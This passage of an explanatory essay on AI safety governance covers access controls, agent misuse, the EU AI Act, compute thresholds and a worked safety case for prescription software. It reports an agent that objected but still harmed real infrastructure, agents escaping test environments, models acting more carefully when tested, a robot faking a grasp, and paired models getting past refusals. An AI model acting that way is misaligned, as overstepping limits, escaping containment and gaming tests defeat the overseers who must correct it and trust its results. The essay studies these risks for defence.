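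Developers can also supply some of the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that users prove who they are, for example by showing they work at a particular institution. A classifier would sort the model's answers into categories such as advanced virology, and the system would release an answer only to someone with the right credentials. This would distinguish a virologist from an anonymous stranger, but it wouldn't reveal what the virologist meant to do with the answer. The classifier is also a learned component, which someone would have to test.

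### Agents that see more of the context

In the phishing example, a model writes one email and sees nothing else. An agent might also collect details about the victim, build a copy of a bank's login page and store the passwords that people type into it. It would then have much of the context that the model in the example lacked.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that eight of the ten criminals also ask an agent to build the false login page. Ten of the 9,990 other users ask for one too, to train their staff to recognise phishing. An agent that refuses all 18 requests stops eight criminals and ten harmless users. To stop about as many criminals, the model given only the emails had to refuse thousands of harmless requests.

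Criminals would adapt. They could get the email from one model and the login page from another, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues in which pairs of models did what neither would do alone. They could also claim to be running an authorised security test. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company can review an account's hundreds of queries together and use a real attack as evidence of what the user intended, which suggests a defence against the first tactic. The company has that record only if it runs the model itself, because people can use published weights without sending the company any queries.

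The argument from missing context is much weaker for accidents. In the Hugging Face incident, the agent that objected to harming real infrastructure but went ahead anyway had enough information to decide correctly. Better isolation could have contained it, but a developer would also want to change how the model decides, which is a requirement on the model. Evaluators could measure how much context helps by giving an agent the same harmful tasks whole and split into pieces, then comparing how often it refuses.

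### Safety before anyone knows the use

Roel Dobbe, who applied Leveson's accident theory to AI, goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the first full *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts. The report's glossary defined a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as interfaces and filters, and left out the people who use it. It defined safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs.

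Dobbe thinks these definitions confuse safety with reliability. Facial recognition could work perfectly and still help a government persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. He also objects to describing malfunctions as a source of harm that users didn't intend. He argues that developers should prevent the malfunctions they can foresee instead of leaving users to notice them.

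Dobbe concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He is right if the phrase means a model shown to be safe for every use. But people may still be able to use a general-purpose model safely, since a drone with an independent guard can stay inside its airspace even when its AI behaves badly. Dobbe says that engineers should set safety goals for the whole system and translate them into requirements on the model. For the medical practice, one such requirement might be that the model never raises a dose without a doctor's approval.

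He advises considering simpler software for safety-critical work. The practice might not need a language model, because an ordinary program could copy the last approved prescription and send anything unusual to a doctor. This program would be less convenient for patients who write long messages, but much easier to analyse.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, try to connect upstream and downstream safety work instead of choosing between them. Upstream safety concerns what a general-purpose model can do before anyone has settled on a use, such as helping someone make a bomb or escaping human control. Downstream safety concerns hazards in a particular setting. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, engineers would limit the force it can apply to frail people. In a factory, the most important control might be a way to switch off its autonomy before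 maintenance staff come near.

Car engineers already try to analyse some parts without knowing which vehicle they will go into. One of the three researchers advised on a flat electric motor that might drive each wheel separately, both rear wheels together, or other combinations of wheels. Analysing every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

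The downstream engineer has the opposite difficulty. A maritime regulator may have to approve an AI that plans ships' voyages, but McDermid and colleagues say it has neither the legal powers nor the capacity to assess the general-purpose model inside. It needs the developer to report how the model tends to fail, so that engineers can ask what each kind of failure would mean in use. For example, a developer might find that its model sometimes follows instructions hidden in text. For the practice, engineers would then ask whether a paragraph that a patient pastes from a website could change the dose in a draft.

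The setting also determines how good a test result has to be. McDermid and colleagues compare jailbreak tests, in which attackers had success rates in the tens of per cent, with downstream targets of one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours. A jailbreak rate of 20% would be alarming for a model that controls a chemical plant in response to messages from the public, but it might matter little for a tool that only summarises a company's own meetings.

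### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026. A system is high-risk mainly because of its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan, and the same language model could be part of all three.

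| Who has the duty | Examples of what they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models | Document the model and summarise its training content; for very capable models, use outside testers | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Providers and deployers of systems for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | Manage risks and arrange human oversight | From 2 December 2027 |
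| Providers and deployers of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The same | From 2 August 2028 |

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

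Lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026, on quality management for AI providers, and were still working on the rest. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) gives the same new dates and says they don't depend on when the standards appear.

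If the prescription software counts as a medical device, the duties for high-risk systems would probably apply to it from August 2028. They would generally apply to a system already on the market by then only if somebody significantly changed its design. A systems-based analyst would find this rule too narrow, because a hospital could make the software more dangerous by changing when the hospital sends its messages, even if nobody altered the software.

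For now, the EU has more power over the companies that train models than over those that use them for high-risk purposes. Dobbe would probably have preferred the reverse. But some rules on systems and their use already apply. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a company offering a chatbot under its own brand must tell people they are talking to an AI, and an organisation that uses AI to make deepfakes must disclose them. According to GeekWeek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów* (2026), a company can't avoid responsibility for its product by pointing out that another firm built the model.

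Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban depends on consent, which Narayanan and Kapoor said a model can't determine. A developer could comply by blocking all such images of real people, or the company running the service could check for consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day of the ban the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta, under a different law, about the spread of "nudification" apps on their services, though these companies may have built neither the apps nor the models behind them.

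Duties on model providers can also depend on what happens around the model. A duty to report incidents, for example, works only if the company has monitoring that detects them and staff who pass on what they find. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about agents that had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

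### What a compute threshold can stand for

Regulators need some way to decide which models deserve the most attention before anyone has tested them. They often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train the model. For a typical language model, a rule of thumb is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of words and pieces of words in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion pieces, takes about

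6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumed that a general-purpose model posed a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This model would be above that threshold but below 10²⁶, the figure that Narayanan and Kapoor said policymakers had settled on "rather arbitrarily".

A company can estimate training compute before training starts, and an inspector can check the estimate against records of the computers used. Among models trained with similar methods at about the same time, more compute usually means greater ability. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose which developers must test their models and report the results, and it spares small developers the expense.

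A training-compute threshold can't show that a model above it is dangerous or that one below it is safe. Training methods improve, so a later model may do the same things with less compute. Dobbe mentions the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models reportedly matched leading ones using much less compute. Developers can also make a trained model more capable by giving it tools or more time to reason, with little or no extra training compute. The threshold also doesn't account for the setting in which a model is used. A small model whose prescriptions go straight to the pharmacy could easily harm more patients than a large one whose drafts a nurse checks.

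### A safety case for the prescription software

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University describes a further problem with dividing duties among companies. If each company reduces the hazards of its own component, nobody may check whether the reductions add up to less harm. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the authorities built a flood control system for $14.5 billion. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure, which the new system didn't repair, had also contributed to the deaths of nearly 1,400 people.

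A safety case, the kind of structured argument that Mylius examined with STPA, can combine the separate pieces of evidence. McDermid and colleagues propose building it from modules, so that an argument about a general-purpose model can support one about a particular use, which in turn supports one about the whole system.

Suppose the medical practice had three dangerous orders a year before it bought the software, and decides to accept no more than that. The main claim is that *for repeat prescriptions at this practice, no more than three dangerous orders a year will reach the pharmacy system*. Three smaller claims support it, all with invented evidence:

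| Claim | Kind of evidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model isn't more careful when it recognises a test | Internals | On 1,000 deliberately difficult requests it wrote 40 dangerous drafts, and 42 when researchers suppressed the activity linked to being tested |
| 2. In tests on ordinary requests, fewer than one draft in 1,000 is dangerous when the model writes it | Model tests | No dangerous drafts in 3,000 old requests chosen at random |
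| 3. The nurse and an automatic record check stop at least 19 in 20 dangerous drafts | System analysis | STPA identified how drafts become dangerous; a trial in normal working conditions used planted errors and records that changed after drafting |

The evidence for claim 2 is strong enough because, if one draft in 1,000 were dangerous, the chance of finding none in 3,000 would be about 5% (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05).

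The practice handles about 20,800 drafts a year. By claims 1 and 2, fewer than 21 of them should be dangerous when the model writes them. From its old records, the practice expects about 21 more to become dangerous while they wait, because a hospital stops a drug. By claim 3, no more than one in 20 of these gets through:

(21 + 21) × 1/20 ≈ 2 dangerous orders a year.

If the practice withdraws the evidence from internals, claim 1 fails. Claim 2 still describes how the model did on the old requests, but the practice can't assume that the model drafts as carefully for real patients. The main claim therefore loses its support, even though no test result has changed.

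Claim 2 fails without the model tests, because nobody knows how many dangerous drafts there are. The nurse and the record check still stop 19 in 20 of them. But if one in every 200 drafts were dangerous when the model wrote it, there would be 104 a year, plus the 21 that become dangerous later. About six of these 125 would reach the pharmacy system, which is twice the limit.

Without the system analysis and its trial, claim 3 fails. Both claims about the model still hold, but the practice has no evidence that anything stops the 42 dangerous drafts.

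Claim 1 has the weakest support, because researchers can't be sure that suppressing a few directions removes everything the model uses to recognise a test. The practice could replace this claim by measuring the model in actual use, with a doctor rechecking 3,000 real drafts, which the practice would accumulate in under eight weeks. A company that fears one rare and catastrophic action by an agent can't wait to see how often it happens, so evidence from the model's internals could matter much more in that case, if it were reliable enough.

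Three organisations would probably have to contribute to the case. Only a company with access to the weights can do the work behind claim 1. The software supplier could run the tests for claim 2, and the practice would have to study its own nurse for claim 3. If the supplier switched to a new model, all three claims would need new evidence, including claim 3, because the nurse might catch fewer of the new model's mistakes. The case covers only dangerous orders, so the practice would need a second argument to show that patients don't run out of medicine while their drafts wait.

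McDermid and colleagues describe four arguments that other researchers have suggested for the safety of advanced AI. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model can be trusted to behave as intended, or that a credible AI adviser judges it safe. The prescription case relies mostly on controls. It can't rely on inability, since any model able to write prescriptions can write a dangerous one. McDermid and colleagues are doubtful about AI advisers, because an adviser trained on the same data may have the same weaknesses as the model it judges.

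The Knight essay criticises safety cases from the UK's AI Security Institute for starting with a model's capabilities and then working out how they might cause harm. It argues that governance should start with the harms and work back. The prescription case does this, because its main claim is about dangerous orders. The inability argument is still useful when it works, because a model that can't do something dangerous can't do it in any setting.

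### Safety cases before training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers prepare safety cases before frontier training runs, the runs that produce the most capable models. Developers would then need evidence of safety earlier, before the model exists.

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) argued that regulators shouldn't wait until an AI is finished to decide whether to allow its use. One reason is that tests of a finished model can mislead. He mentions a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. His other reason is that an advanced AI might do harm during development. The Hugging Face break-in supports this second reason because it happened during a test.

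A safety case written before training would look very different from the practice's, because the developer would have no internals to examine and no drafts to test. Claims like 1 and 2 could rest only on results from earlier models and on promises to test the new one at set points. Most of the evidence would have to concern the company, such as how it isolates the computers, what its monitors cover and who has the authority to stop the run. STPA is well suited to finding gaps in such arrangements. A compute threshold could also help, because planned compute is one of the few things about the new model that a regulator can know in advance.

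A developer writing its own safety case has an interest in reaching a favourable conclusion. McDermid and colleagues see merit in a proposal to have a separate team write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case, and to give regulators both.
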